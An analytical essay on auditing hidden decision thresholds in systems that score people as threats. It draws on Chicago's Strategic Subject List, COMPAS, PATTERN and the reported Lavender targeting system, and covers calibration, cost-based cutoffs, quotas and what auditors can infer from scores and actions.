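# Auditing decision thresholds in learned systems that score individuals as threats

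## How a threat score becomes an action

A threat score is a computer system's numerical estimate of the danger a person poses. Police forces, prisons, border agencies and armies use these scores when choosing whom to stop, visit, detain, keep in prison or, in war, strike. Many scores are persistent, meaning the agency keeps them on file and updates them, so they can affect a person long after the system first computes them. The action is what the agency does to someone because of the score. The threshold, or cutoff, is the score at or above which the agency acts or the system recommends that it act.

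Operators sometimes keep their threshold secret or disclose a different one from the one they use. In either case, the threshold that governs action is a hidden threshold. Any kind of score can have one, whether the system produces the score by machine learning, by adding up points on a statistically fitted scale, or by following handwritten rules. The cutoff works the same way in all three, and so does the arithmetic in this section.

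### The chain in one city

The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how the Strategic Subject List, a statistical model, was built and used. The police sent arrest and crime records, with the names removed, to a research team at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The team's model used a handful of attributes, including a person's age at the latest arrest, arrests for weapons offences and incidents in which the person was the victim of a shooting. It estimated how likely the person was to become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, over the next 18 months. The police then put the names back and loaded the scores onto a dashboard that all department personnel could open.

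Police then used the score to help decide who got a "custom notification", a contact that was supposed to connect people at risk with social services but could also expose them to harsher charges at their next arrest. District commanders may also have used the score as one of ten criteria for a programme of enhanced prosecution. In March 2015 officers began including it in arrest reports, which outside agencies could read.

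The system scored everyone whom the police had arrested in the four years before the calculation, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, when a new model replaced them, so a person could stay out of trouble for more than two years and keep the same score.

*Eight Problems With Police “Threat Scores”* (Stanley, 2016) describes Beware, a commercial product that police in Fresno, California, used to score people from commercial records, public records and social media posts. Its output was a red, yellow or green light, which is a simple kind of risk band. Stanley doubts that the product used machine learning, but if the colours were based on a score, there must have been cutoffs between them. The vendor kept its scoring method secret, so nobody outside the company could check where those cutoffs were.

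### The rule, and what the number means

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the last link of the chain as a one-line rule. Let x stand for everything the system has on file about a person, s(x) for the score it computes from that file, and t for the threshold. Then:

act if s(x) ≥ t, and otherwise do not act.

The score is meant to approximate the true risk r(x), the probability that a person with file x is a threat. In the running example, this is the probability that a defendant awaiting trial would commit a violent crime if released. Nobody observes r(x), and the score may approximate it badly. The score also need not be a probability. Plenty of tools report a whole number from 1 to 10.

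Calibration ties the score to the risk. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict sense, in which a score is calibrated if 30% of the people who score 0.3 turn out to be threats, and likewise for every other value. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a looser sense, common in the fairness literature, which requires only that people with the same score carry the same risk whatever group they belong to.

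The same score can correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. COMPAS, a commercial tool, scores American defendants from 1 to 10. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women at seven were about as risky as men at five. A court that detained everyone at seven or above would therefore hold women to a stricter standard, detaining them at a lower risk of reoffending than men. An auditor who checked only that the cutoff was the same for everyone would miss this difference.

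A score can pass a calibration test and still not be good. If a police force gave every resident the average risk of their neighbourhood, the scores would be calibrated in the strict sense but useless for telling one neighbour from another. Calibration also establishes only what a score of 80 means, and the agency decides separately whether to act on it.

### One model, two policies

Suppose an agency scores 100,000 people from 0 to 100 each month, and 100 of them are real threats. The agency says it acts on everyone who scores 80 or more, but its actual threshold is 70.

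| Cutoff | Real threats flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (stated) | 60 | about 100 | 37.5% | 40 |
| 70 (actual) | 90 | about 999 | 8.3% | 10 |

Both rows use the same model, data and scores. Yet at a threshold of 70, the agency acts on nearly seven times as many people, and more than nine in ten of them are harmless. There is a case for the lower threshold, since it catches 30 threats that the higher one misses. But it is a different policy from the one the public heard about.

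The low share of correct flags comes mostly from the base rate, the proportion of real threats in the whole population, which here is one in a thousand. At a cutoff of 70, the system wrongly flags only 1% of the 99,900 harmless people, but that still puts 999 of them on the list, alongside 90 real threats. When real threats are this rare, a small shift in the cutoff can greatly change the make-up of the flagged group.

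The table also shows that the agency's score is not a probability in percent. If it were a calibrated probability, at least 80% of the people scoring 80 or above would be real threats, but only 37.5% are. Readers can easily mistake "80" for "80% likely" on any scale that runs to 100.

Real figures can look worse than the invented ones. In the version of the Chicago list that the city released, Upturn (2017) counted 287,404 people out of 398,684 with scores over 250, the level at which the police said that a person drew heightened scrutiny. According to Chicago magazine, only 3.6% of the people on the list had been a party to violence, as victim or offender. That is about 14,350 people. Even if every one of them scored above 250, they would make up only about 5% of the people above the line. (The 3.6% counts past involvement, whereas the score was a forecast, so this is a rough check and no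 measure of how well the model predicted.)

### Why ranking accuracy does not help

Developers tend to defend a risk model by citing its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen person who turns out to be a threat has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 100%, and one no better than chance has an AUC of 50%. The AUC does not depend on the threshold t.

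The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real threats that the system flags against the share of harmless people that it flags, with one point for each possible cutoff. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) notes, in a discussion of medical tests, that selecting a point on the curve means selecting a threshold. The invented agency's stated policy, which flags 0.1% of harmless people and 60% of real threats, and its real policy, which flags 1% and 90%, are two points on the same curve. The AUC is the area under the whole curve, so it is the same whichever point the agency uses.

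The AUC would also be high, at about 95%, even if the agency's scores showed only whether a person was below 70, in the 70s, or at 80 or above. An operator could truthfully advertise that figure while more than nine in ten of its actions were against harmless people.

*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) shows that halving every score a model produces leaves its AUC unchanged, because the people stay in the same order. But if the invented agency halved its scores and left its cutoff at 70, no score could exceed 50 and it would never act on anyone again.

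Their main criminal justice case is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to sort federal prisoners into risk categories. The department has repeatedly changed the tool's cut points. It relied on AUC to justify the tool, but has since conceded that the measure is "less useful for gauging the accuracy of a risk tool as used in practice". An auditor can learn something about the model from the AUC values in a validation report, but can't use them to assess the cutoff.

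### Where the costs would put the threshold

When the model does not fix the threshold, decision theory has a standard way to derive one from the stakes. In the simple version, acting causes a loss c, whoever the person turns out to be, and acting on a real threat averts a loss b. For a person with risk r, holding back has an expected loss of r × b, and acting has a loss of c. The two are equal when r = c/b, and acting has the lower expected loss only above that risk.

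Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the general form. They assign a value to each of the four ways a decision can turn out:

- b₀₀, the benefit of leaving a harmless person alone
- b₁₁, the benefit of acting on a real threat
- c₀₁, the cost of leaving a real threat alone
- c₁₀, the cost of acting on a harmless person

The expected value of leaving someone alone is then b₀₀(1 − r) − c₀₁r, and the expected value of acting is b₁₁r − c₁₀(1 − r). Acting is at least as good when

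r ≥ (b₀₀ + c₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + c₀₁ + c₁₀).

The terms simplify for pretrial detention. Every detention has a cost c_det, and preventing a crime has a benefit b_crime, so b₁₁ is b_crime − c_det, c₁₀ is c_det, and the other two terms are zero. The right-hand side becomes c_det / b_crime. If society is willing to detain up to four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is a risk of 25%.

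At the invented agency, lowering the cutoff from 80 to 70 adds 929 people, of whom 30 are real threats (3.2%, or one in 31). Under the same four-to-one valuation, that rate is far too low to justify acting on them, while acting on the 160 people who score 80 or above is justified for the group as a whole. The lower cutoff is justified only if stopping one threat is worth about 31 actions. That may be easy to accept when the action is a visit from a social worker, but few people would accept it for detention, let alone a strike.

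An auditor can use this kind of calculation in reverse to find the valuation that a known cutoff implies. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that every threshold implies a judgement about how bad the two kinds of error are relative to each other, whether or not anyone made it consciously. Flores and colleagues show that a developer who evaluates a system by its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, in effect treats a wrongful detention and a wrongful release as equally bad, even without deciding to. Judging the invented agency this way gives absurd results, because accuracy is about 99.0% at a cutoff of 70, about 99.9% at 80, and highest if the agency never acts on anybody.

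The backward reading, from threshold to costs, assumes that the operator weighed costs at all. An agency may instead have chosen 70 because it had staff for about a thousand cases a month, which is closer to a quota than to a judgement about harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel's analysis of the formula also assumes a risk-neutral decision maker, costs that are the same for every individual, and a score that equals the true risk. They note that limited resources and effects on third parties complicate the result. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), calls the quantity that such a rule maximises "immediate utility" because it leaves out the long-term effects of detaining people. Most importantly, the formula only gives the threshold an agency should use once somebody has stated the costs, so an auditor needs evidence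 about what the agency did to find its actual threshold.

### Three questions for an auditor

That evidence has to answer three questions, which are easy to run together.

A system that scores people may not have a threshold. The chance of action might jump at some score, climb gradually, or have little to do with the score. Chicago's prosecution programme may have had no cutoff if a commander weighed the score informally against nine other criteria.

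An auditor can be sure that the rate of action jumps at some score without being able to tell whether the jump comes at 70 or 73, particularly if few people score in that range. For the invented agency, with 929 people scoring in the 70s, a difference of a few points could mean hundreds more or fewer actions.

An auditor can check whether the operator's stated threshold is the one in use only if the statement specifies the score, the action and the period. In Chicago, the stated threshold of 250 was tied to "heightened scrutiny", which could mean almost anything. It is hard to believe that the police gave special attention to 287,404 people, about 72% of the list. Either the phrase meant very little or the police used a higher cutoff in practice, and the published number isn't enough to tell which. The invented agency's claim, "we act at 80", is easier to test because an auditor can compare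 it with the agency's own records.

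## Where the threshold can sit

Suppose an auditor finds that an agency acts on people who score 70, although it says it acts at 80. The real cutoff could be set in the model, a table or a software setting, or it could result from limited staff time or office habit. The auditor needs to know which, because the location determines who can change the threshold, how fast, and what trace the change leaves.

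### A step inside the score function

The score function can also contain a jump. Suppose the agency's program computes a raw score, and its last line then adds ten points to any raw score of 70 or more, up to a maximum of 100. The agency acts at a final score of 80, as it says it does. But a person with a raw score of 70 gets a final score of 80, so the threshold on the raw score is 70.

A programmer can write such a step by hand. A points scale can have much the same effect if one fact, such as an arrest for a weapons offence, adds so many points that it puts almost anyone over the threshold. A machine-learning model can also learn a step from its training data without anyone intending it, and a later section covers the methods needed to find one.

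Only the people who maintain the model can change this kind of threshold, and they may work for an outside vendor. They can edit a handwritten rule in minutes, but retraining and testing a learned model usually takes longer. The change leaves a new version of the model, which will give an unchanged file a different score than the old version did. In the example, an auditor who plotted the final scores would also see a gap, because nobody's score falls in the 70s.

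### A table that turns scores into risk bands

Many agencies tie their rules to a risk band rather than a score. An agency might call scores from 0 to 39 "low", 40 to 69 "medium" and 70 to 100 "high", and tell officers to visit everyone in the high band. It could then truthfully announce that it visits "high-risk individuals", but nobody could tell that the threshold is 70 without the table that maps scores to bands.

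Officials can move the threshold by changing either the table or the rule. If they change the rule to extend the visits to the medium band, the threshold drops from 70 to 40, even though the band limits stay the same. US immigration authorities made this kind of change when they altered what their detention tool recommended for a given level of risk.

When a table converts scores into risk bands, policy staff can usually move the cut points without a new model, as soon as they get a signature. The US Justice Department did this when it repeatedly changed the cut points of PATTERN, its tool for federal prisoners. These changes produce a revised manual and move some people into a different band even though their scores stay the same. But if an agency keeps only the band on file, an auditor can't tell whether a person's band changed because of a new score or a new table.

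It would be natural to assume that "high" stands for a stated probability, such as a 25% chance of violence. Agencies often choose the limits to put a desired share of people in each band instead. The two methods work differently:

- To fill the top band with a share q of the population, the agency sorts everyone by score and sets the cutoff so that a share q lies at or above it.
- To make the top band mean a probability p, the agency finds the lowest score at which the true risk reaches p.

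The first method needs only the scores, which the agency has on the first day, while the second requires somebody to follow people at each score for months or years to record outcomes. When real threats are rare, there may be too few at any one score for a reliable estimate. The agency's own actions also distort the outcomes, since a person in detention has little chance to commit the predicted crime.

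Staffing is another reason. A manager with enough officers for a thousand visits a month wants a band of about a thousand people, and a probability cutoff doesn't guarantee that number. If one resident in a thousand is a real threat, a band limited to people who are more likely than not to be violent might be almost empty, and few agencies would pay for a tool that hardly ever rated anyone high-risk.

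The label "high risk" therefore often means only that someone scores higher than most other people. At the invented agency, an officer who takes it to mean "probably dangerous" will be wrong about more than nine in ten of the people in the high band.

### A setting in the software that reads the score

The score may also pass unaltered to a second program, which compares it with a threshold set in a settings file or on an administrator's screen. Anyone with the right permissions can change that threshold in seconds without changing the model, the scores or the published manual.

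This is the easiest threshold to change without leaving a record. Unless the software logs changes to its settings, the new value overwrites the old one. The remaining evidence is indirect, mainly a jump in the number of people flagged from one day to the next with no matching change in the scores. If the invented agency lowered its setting from 80 to 70 on a Friday and restored it on Monday, its monthly score files would not show the change. An auditor would need a dated list of the people flagged that weekend.

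### Lavender

The most serious allegation of a movable cutoff concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham with the news site Local Call, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to these sources, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every person from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

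Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the method using a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes to be either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain some people the military already suspects of militancy and many unlabelled people. The model identifies characteristics the suspects share, then searches for them in everyone else.

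This method makes it hard to give any cutoff a fixed meaning. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the labelled militants are a random sample of all militants. If c is the share of militants who carry a label, then for a person with file x:

chance of being labelled = c × chance of being a militant.

The model can estimate the left-hand side from its data, but converting that estimate into the chance that a person is a militant requires knowing c. If the estimate is 20%, the chance that the person is a militant is 40% when half of all militants are labelled and 80% when a quarter are. One of the officers, whom +972 calls B., said the army hadn't known who the junior operatives were before the war, so c must have been very uncertain. The labelled group was also probably not a random sample of militants, since intelligence services tend to know more about senior people.

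Two main statements describe how people set the cutoff. In a lecture, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained, the head of AI said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," and added that people of flesh and blood make the decisions in the end. B. described constant pressure from above to produce more targets, and said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

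Four of the article's sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians, about 1.6% of Gaza's population, as suspected militants. B. called this the figure "at its peak" and said that the numbers changed all the time depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". So 37,000 was the size of the list under one of the broader settings, and it doesn't by itself show how many people the army attacked.

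His phrase about the bar could describe two changes. Lowering the cutoff from, say, 80 to 70 marks more people without changing anyone's rating. Broadening the definition of an operative in the training data raises the ratings of people who resemble the newly included group, even if the cutoff stays the same. There is some evidence that the second change occurred. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. B. recalled that under broader definitions the system marked police officers and civil defence workers. An auditor who had only the cutoff's history would miss this kind of change.

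The sources also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had been right about roughly 90% of them, after which the army approved sweeping use of its lists. A sample of that size can give a decent estimate, but only for the cutoff and definition in force on the day of the check. The real numbers aren't public, but an invented example shows how a lower cutoff could change the accuracy. If 20,000 people were above the original cutoff and 90% of them were militants, and a lower cutoff added 17,000 people of whom 60% were militants, accuracy over the whole list would fall to about 76%. It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct, because the article refers to affiliation with Hamas in one place and membership in its military wing in another.

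The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian, which published the officers' claims alongside +972, that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said the database is not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Its claim to have no such AI system is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which one of the military's own officers presented a tool for finding new terrorists. Outsiders would find it harder to test the claim about independent examination.

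In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott tries to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that the military is describing the tools' intended purpose and procedure, while the officers are describing what happened under pressure in the first weeks. That seems plausible, but it is a hypothesis based on the same public statements. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment on the article that unnamed sources may or may not be well informed and unbiased, and that Elliott treated their claims as established.

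More testimony followed in 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor and based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. It supports the claims about the cutoff less than the number of interviews suggests. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the interviewees discuss many different subjects, that the film draws on Abraham's earlier investigations, and that it offers no independent verification of the testimony. The filmmakers say they verified their sources' identities and the cases they described, and that Guardian editors had access to the underlying material. The military repeated its denial in October. According to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, it now calls Lavender "a database that assists intelligence analysts".

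Researchers have since described the cutoff more definitely. In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock says that a threshold "can be set in the system" and that everyone above it becomes a target. Her co-author, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, cites journalistic investigations, including +972's, as the source of what they know about the system's data, so their account does not independently confirm the cutoff.

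None of the officers gave the cutoff as a number, and only B. said that it fell on slow days. He didn't say who had the authority to lower it, or whether anyone recorded the change. The sources' dates also don't fit together well. The army reportedly approved sweeping use of the lists about two weeks into the war, yet another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If E. is right, the army had largely stopped attacking such people by the time it approved the lists. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The public evidence makes it likely that Lavender or a closely related system had an adjustable cutoff, but it is much weaker on where that cutoff lay and how many people died because someone moved it.

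### A quota rule

Under a quota rule, the agency acts on a fixed number or share of the highest scorers. If it can handle k cases, the threshold is the score of the kth person on the ranked list. Whoever controls the budget can change k, but the threshold can also move without anyone deciding to move it when the population or its scores change.

Suppose the invented agency takes the top 1,000 people each month, and the 929 people who score in the 70s are spread evenly from 70 to 79. The 160 people at 80 or above come first, and the remaining 840 places go to people in the 70s, which puts the cutoff at about 71. The agency then merges with a neighbour of the same size whose residents have the same distribution of scores. There are now twice as many people at every score but still 1,000 places, so the cutoff rises to about 76. Someone with a score of 73 drops off the list even though nothing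 about them has changed.

When more people tie on a score than the agency has places left, a further rule has to determine which of them it acts on. Before the merger, the agency had about four places left when it reached the 93 people with a score of exactly 70. The rule may be the order of the names in the database, and the agency may never have thought about it.

A quota is recognisable because the number of actions stays almost constant from month to month while the lowest score that leads to action drifts. A fixed cutoff tends to produce the reverse. An agency that works to a quota may have no record of any threshold, and its officials could honestly say they never chose one.

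Outside security work, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients and rank them for investigation. When investigators work down a list like that until they run out of time, the cutoff is the score of the last person they reach, and hiring another investigator lowers it.

Pressure for numbers can turn a fixed cutoff into something close to a quota, as in B.'s account of Lavender, where the threshold fell when targets ran short. The demand for more targets reached the top of the government. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts a cabinet exchange from about 48 hours into the war, reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved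 targets. The exchange concerned targets of every kind and isn't evidence about Lavender's ratings, but it makes B.'s description of the pressure easier to believe.

### A human rule or habit

Finally, the threshold can sit with the people who receive the score. Officers may have a written instruction to act at 80. Over time, a team may also learn that its supervisor approves anything above 70 and stop sending up cases below that. A manager can change a written rule with a memo and an unwritten one with a remark in a meeting, and a habit can drift for months without anyone noticing. Unlike a memo, a habit may leave no trace except in what staff did and what they remember.

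+972 Magazine's sources described several human steps after Lavender's rating. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man. He could then permit the bombing, subject to an estimate of the harm to civilians. Another source, who worked with a system that tracked marked people to their homes, said that one day he added about 1,200 new targets to it on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. If that is accurate, a fairly junior officer greatly widened the group of people open to attack without changing Lavender's cutoff, and a log of Lavender's settings would not have recorded it.

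An unnamed military source in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* describes a far stricter process with five stages: intelligence work, operational planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a reassessment as new information arrives. He says that inclusion in Lavender doesn't make a person a target.

Some human thresholds decide only who has to approve an action. The documentary *NAZA* alleges that officers could approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians when the target was a junior operative, and up to 200 when the target was a senior commander. The military replied that the film had confused permission to kill a fixed number of civilians with the levels at which a more senior commander must approve the strike, and may refuse. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026)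 reports that the military said the actual levels were "much lower" but didn't give them. These cutoffs apply to expected deaths, not to a person's rating. Still, the military admits that thresholds exist while keeping their values secret, so nobody outside can check its correction.

AI companies that report users to the police also rely on a human threshold. At OpenAI, automated systems flag accounts and people then decide which ones to refer. The company revised its referral rule after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Such a revision can lead reviewers to refer more of the flagged accounts without any change to the flagging software. When the rule is in words, an auditor has no number to look up, so the best evidence would be both versions of the text, with their dates, and the reviewers' decisions on borderline cases before and after the change.

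### When several thresholds apply at once

An agency may have thresholds in several of these places. The effective threshold is the highest one if a person's score has to reach all of them before the agency acts, and the lowest if reaching any one is enough. For example, the invented agency's manual might set the threshold at 80 while its software alerts officers at 70. The effective threshold is then 70 if officers act on every alert, and 80 if they first check each alert against the manual.

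The dispute over Lavender depends on the same point. If analysts examined every marked person as thoroughly as the military says, a lower cutoff gave them more files to read and perhaps few additional people to attack. If they spent 20 seconds on each person and checked only the person's sex, almost every man whom the lower cutoff added became a target. The share of marked people whom reviewers rejected would distinguish these accounts. The closest public evidence is a claim by the Israeli academic Tal Mimran, which Elliott reports, that lawyers and commanders sent machine-proposed targets back "at times", a phrase that could describe almost any rate.

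## What scores and actions reveal, and what they cannot

Outside auditors can seldom see an agency's system settings or attend the meetings where staff learn which cases to escalate. More often they get a file of scores, a list of the people the agency acted on, or a total from an annual report. Statisticians say such evidence identifies a threshold if only one value could have produced it. If two values would have produced the same evidence, auditors can't tell which one the agency used, even with more evidence of the same kind.

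Suppose for now that the agency acts on everyone who scores t or more and on nobody else. Real agencies make exceptions, so finding their cutoff takes statistical estimation as well as logic. The logic uses only the relation between score and action, so it is the same for every kind of score.

### Scores without actions

Say a whistleblower gives the auditor the invented agency's score file for March. Of the 100,000 people in it, 98,911 score below 70, 929 score in the 70s, and 160 score 80 or above. The auditor can work out how many people any cutoff would affect. A cutoff of 70 would affect 1,089 people, and a cutoff of 80 would affect 160.

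But the March file doesn't help in choosing between those cutoffs, because the agency computes the scores before anyone compares them with a threshold. The file would look the same if the threshold were 70, 80 or 95, or if nobody ever read the scores. Even a gap that points to a step inside the model doesn't show whom the agency acts on.

### Totals

Agencies publish totals more readily than data about individuals. If an agency reports only that it acted on 1,089 people in March, an auditor can't rule out any cutoff, because the auditor doesn't know how many people score above each one.

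Combined with the score file, the same total shows that at least 929 of the 1,089 people acted on scored below 80, since only 160 people in the file scored 80 or above. In general, if an agency acts on A people and N(t) people score t or more, at least A − N(t) of the people it acted on scored below t. This holds even if the agency doesn't apply a strict cutoff. If it does, the total also shows that the threshold is 70, the only whole-number cutoff with exactly 1,089 people at or above it.

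The subtraction works only if the total and the file cover the same people and month, and if the total counts each person once. An agency that visited 160 people about seven times each could accurately report 1,089 actions. The auditor also can't tell from a total why the agency acted. It might have acted on the 160 people at 80 or above because of their scores, and on 929 others because informants had named them. In that case 80 would still be its score threshold, although most of its actions would be against people below it.

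### Actions without scores

Now suppose the auditor has the names of the 1,089 people but no scores. The agency acts on person x if s(x) ≥ t. For any strictly increasing function g, s(x) ≥ t exactly when g(s(x)) ≥ g(t), so a threshold of g(t) on the transformed score selects the same people. If the original threshold is 70, for example, the agency could halve every score and act at 35, or add ten points to every score and act at 80, and the list of names would not change.

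The list doesn't fully determine even the order of the scores, since any score that ranks the 1,089 people on it above the other 98,911 will fit, however it ranks people within each group. For example, the auditor can give a score of 1 to everyone on the list and 0 to everyone else, and set the cutoff at 1. This works for any list, including one that the agency drew by lot. So if the auditor has only a list, "the agency uses a threshold" is useless as a finding because it can't be false.

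The economist Edward Vytlacil proved a more general result in 2002 while studying how to estimate the effect of a treatment that people don't receive at random. A common method relies on something that changes the chance of treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the people, such as which official happens to get a file. It also assumes monotonicity, meaning that if moving files from one official to another leads to treatment for some people who would have gone without, it doesn't take treatment away from anyone else. A second approach assumes that each person has a hidden number and that each official treats everyone whose number reaches that official's cutoff. Vytlacil showed that the two approaches are equivalent, although the second appears to assume more. Any such threshold model satisfies the conditions of the first method, and whenever those conditions hold, one can construct hidden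 numbers and cutoffs that reproduce the decisions.

Suppose files at the invented agency are randomly assigned to two supervisors. If each reviewed every file, the first would act on 1,089 people and the second on 160. If all 160 are among the 1,089, the supervisors behave as though they had different cutoffs on a single scale. If the second would act on even one person whom the first would leave alone, no single scale can describe them both. Unless someone specifies what quantity the thresholds apply to, saying that the supervisors have different thresholds means only that one list contains the other.

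The auditor can't check the nesting directly either, since each file goes to only one supervisor. The auditor can partly check it by testing whether the lenient supervisor acts on at least as large a share of every kind of person, allowing for chance variation. But passing this test would show only that some ordering exists, and that ordering might come from a mixture of the recorded score, informants' tips and the supervisors' hunches.

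An auditor therefore needs a testable claim about a named score, such as "in March, the agency acted on everyone who scored 70 or more on version 4 of its model".

### Scores and actions together

With both the scores and the actions, the auditor can bracket a strict threshold. Let L be the highest score among the people the agency left alone, and H the lowest score among the people it acted on. Then

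L < t ≤ H.

In the full March file, L is 69 and H is 70, so with whole-number scores the threshold must be 70.

A sample gives a wider bracket. If a court orders the agency to hand over 1,000 files chosen at random, only about nine will have scores in the 70s. The auditor might find that the highest scorer left alone has 67 and the lowest scorer acted on has 72, which leaves 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72 as possible cutoffs. This rules out 80. To narrow the bracket, the auditor should ask for files with scores near the suspected cutoff, because more files from people who score 20 would not help.

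The bracket can also be wide because of gaps in the population's scores. If nobody had scored in the 70s in March, L might be 69 and H might be 80. Every cutoff from 70 to 80 would then fit, so the data would be consistent with the agency's claim without testing it.

Read strictly, "we act at 80" means that the agency acts on nobody below 80 and on everybody at 80 or above. One person it acted on at 73 disproves the first part, and one person it left alone at 91 disproves the second, even if thousands of other cases fit the stated cutoff. If the agency does apply a strict cutoff, the person at 73 also shows that it is 73 or lower.

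This is only true if the case is unexplained. Someone may have entered the score wrongly, the system may have updated it after the action, a supervisor may have overridden the recommendation, or the agency may have had a separate legal ground for acting. Before drawing a conclusion, the auditor should ask for the explanation and a record of it from the time of the decision, because an agency's suggestion a year later that there was probably an override doesn't explain much.

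If the agency acted on someone who scored 72 and left alone someone who scored 75, and neither decision has another explanation, no strict threshold on that score fits the evidence. There may still be a fuzzy cutoff, where the chance of action jumps at a certain score, but not all the way from 0 to 1.

### A cutoff or a quota

In March, the rule "act on everyone who scores 70 or more" and the rule "act on the 1,089 highest scorers" select the same people. L is 69 and H is 70 under both rules, so the auditor can't tell which rule was used, even with every score and action for that month.

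The cutoff and the quota give different results only when the distribution of scores changes. If 1,200 people score 70 or more in April, the agency acts on all of them under the cutoff and on 1,089 under the quota.

Round numbers are a weak hint about whether the agency used a cutoff or a quota. A cutoff seems slightly more likely here, because a person would more plausibly choose a cutoff of 70 than a quota of 1,089. If the agency had acted on exactly 1,000 people and the lowest score among them had been 71, a quota would seem slightly more likely.

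### Two thresholds that look like one

If the agency acts on scores of 70 and above in the north of its city and 80 and above in the south, it can hide the difference by subtracting ten points from every southern score before storing it and announcing a single citywide cutoff of 70. It still acts on the same people. An auditor who sees only the stored scores and the actions will find that, in both districts, the agency acted on everyone who scored 70 or above and no one who scored below.

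Ranking people within their own group can have a similar effect. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a proposal, intended as a fairness measure, to give a black defendant who is riskier than 90% of black defendants the same score as a white defendant who is riskier than 90% of white defendants. Using a single cutoff, courts would then detain an equal share of each group, but at different levels of risk unless the groups have the same distribution of risk.

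Someone with data on outcomes could catch the ten-point subtraction. If the original scores meant the same thing in both districts, southerners with a stored score of 70 would turn out more dangerous than northerners with the same stored score, so the stored scores wouldn't be calibrated across districts.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show how a malicious decision maker could pass that test. In their example, he wants to release every white defendant and announces that he will detain anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 30%, whatever their race. In each racial group, 20% of defendants would reoffend. For black defendants, he uses information such as prior arrests to sort people into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, he ignores that information and gives everyone a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated, because black and white defendants with a score of 20% reoffend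 equally often, but every white defendant is released because none scores above 30%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 black defendants, 400 have a true risk of 10%, 400 a risk of 20% and 200 a risk of 40%, for an average of 20%. The court detains the 200 with a 40% risk, of whom 80 would have reoffended. If the white defendants have the same mix of true risks, 200 of them also have a 40% risk, but the court releases all 200.

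In a less crude version, the decision maker adds random noise to accurate risk scores for the favoured group, then fits a standard statistical model that predicts reoffending from the noisy scores. The model's predictions are still calibrated, but they cluster around the group's average because the noise has destroyed information. With enough noise, nobody in the group reaches the cutoff. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes can't tell whether someone added the noise on purpose or the agency had poor data on that group.

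Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that auditors need to inspect the algorithm as well as its decisions. They say there is no evidence that any organisation has deliberately left out information that would separate high and low risks in one group, though carelessness could have the same result. An auditor who can get the underlying files can fit a new model and check whether it separates high and low risks much better than the official score does, but only in one group. That result would show that the official score is missing information, but not whether anyone left it out on purpose.

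### The prisoner with a seven

PATTERN, the risk tool for American federal prisons, gives each prisoner a "general" score for the risk of any new crime and a separate score for the risk of violent crime. The developers used a machine-learning method, boosted regression, to choose the items and their weights, but the finished tool is a points scale. Cut points sort each score into minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the prisoner's final level is the higher of the two. A low score helps the prisoner, so the cutoff for minimum risk is the highest score that still qualifies.

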